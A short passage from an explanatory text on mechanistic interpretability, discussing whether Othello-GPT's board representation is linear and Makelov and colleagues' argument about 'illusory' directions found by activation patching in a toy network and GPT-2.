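Further experiments can sometimes narrow the choice. For Othello-GPT, the linear account is simpler than the nonlinear one and explains why some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. For the toy network, Makelov and colleagues concede that calling one direction illusory is artificial, since rotating the hidden layer swaps which direction is illusory. In GPT-2, they argue, a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream, and it makes more sense to keep these separate because different components have different functions. Their argument is reasonable, but it depends on a judgement about what makes a good explanation,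 and patching experiments can't test that judgement.
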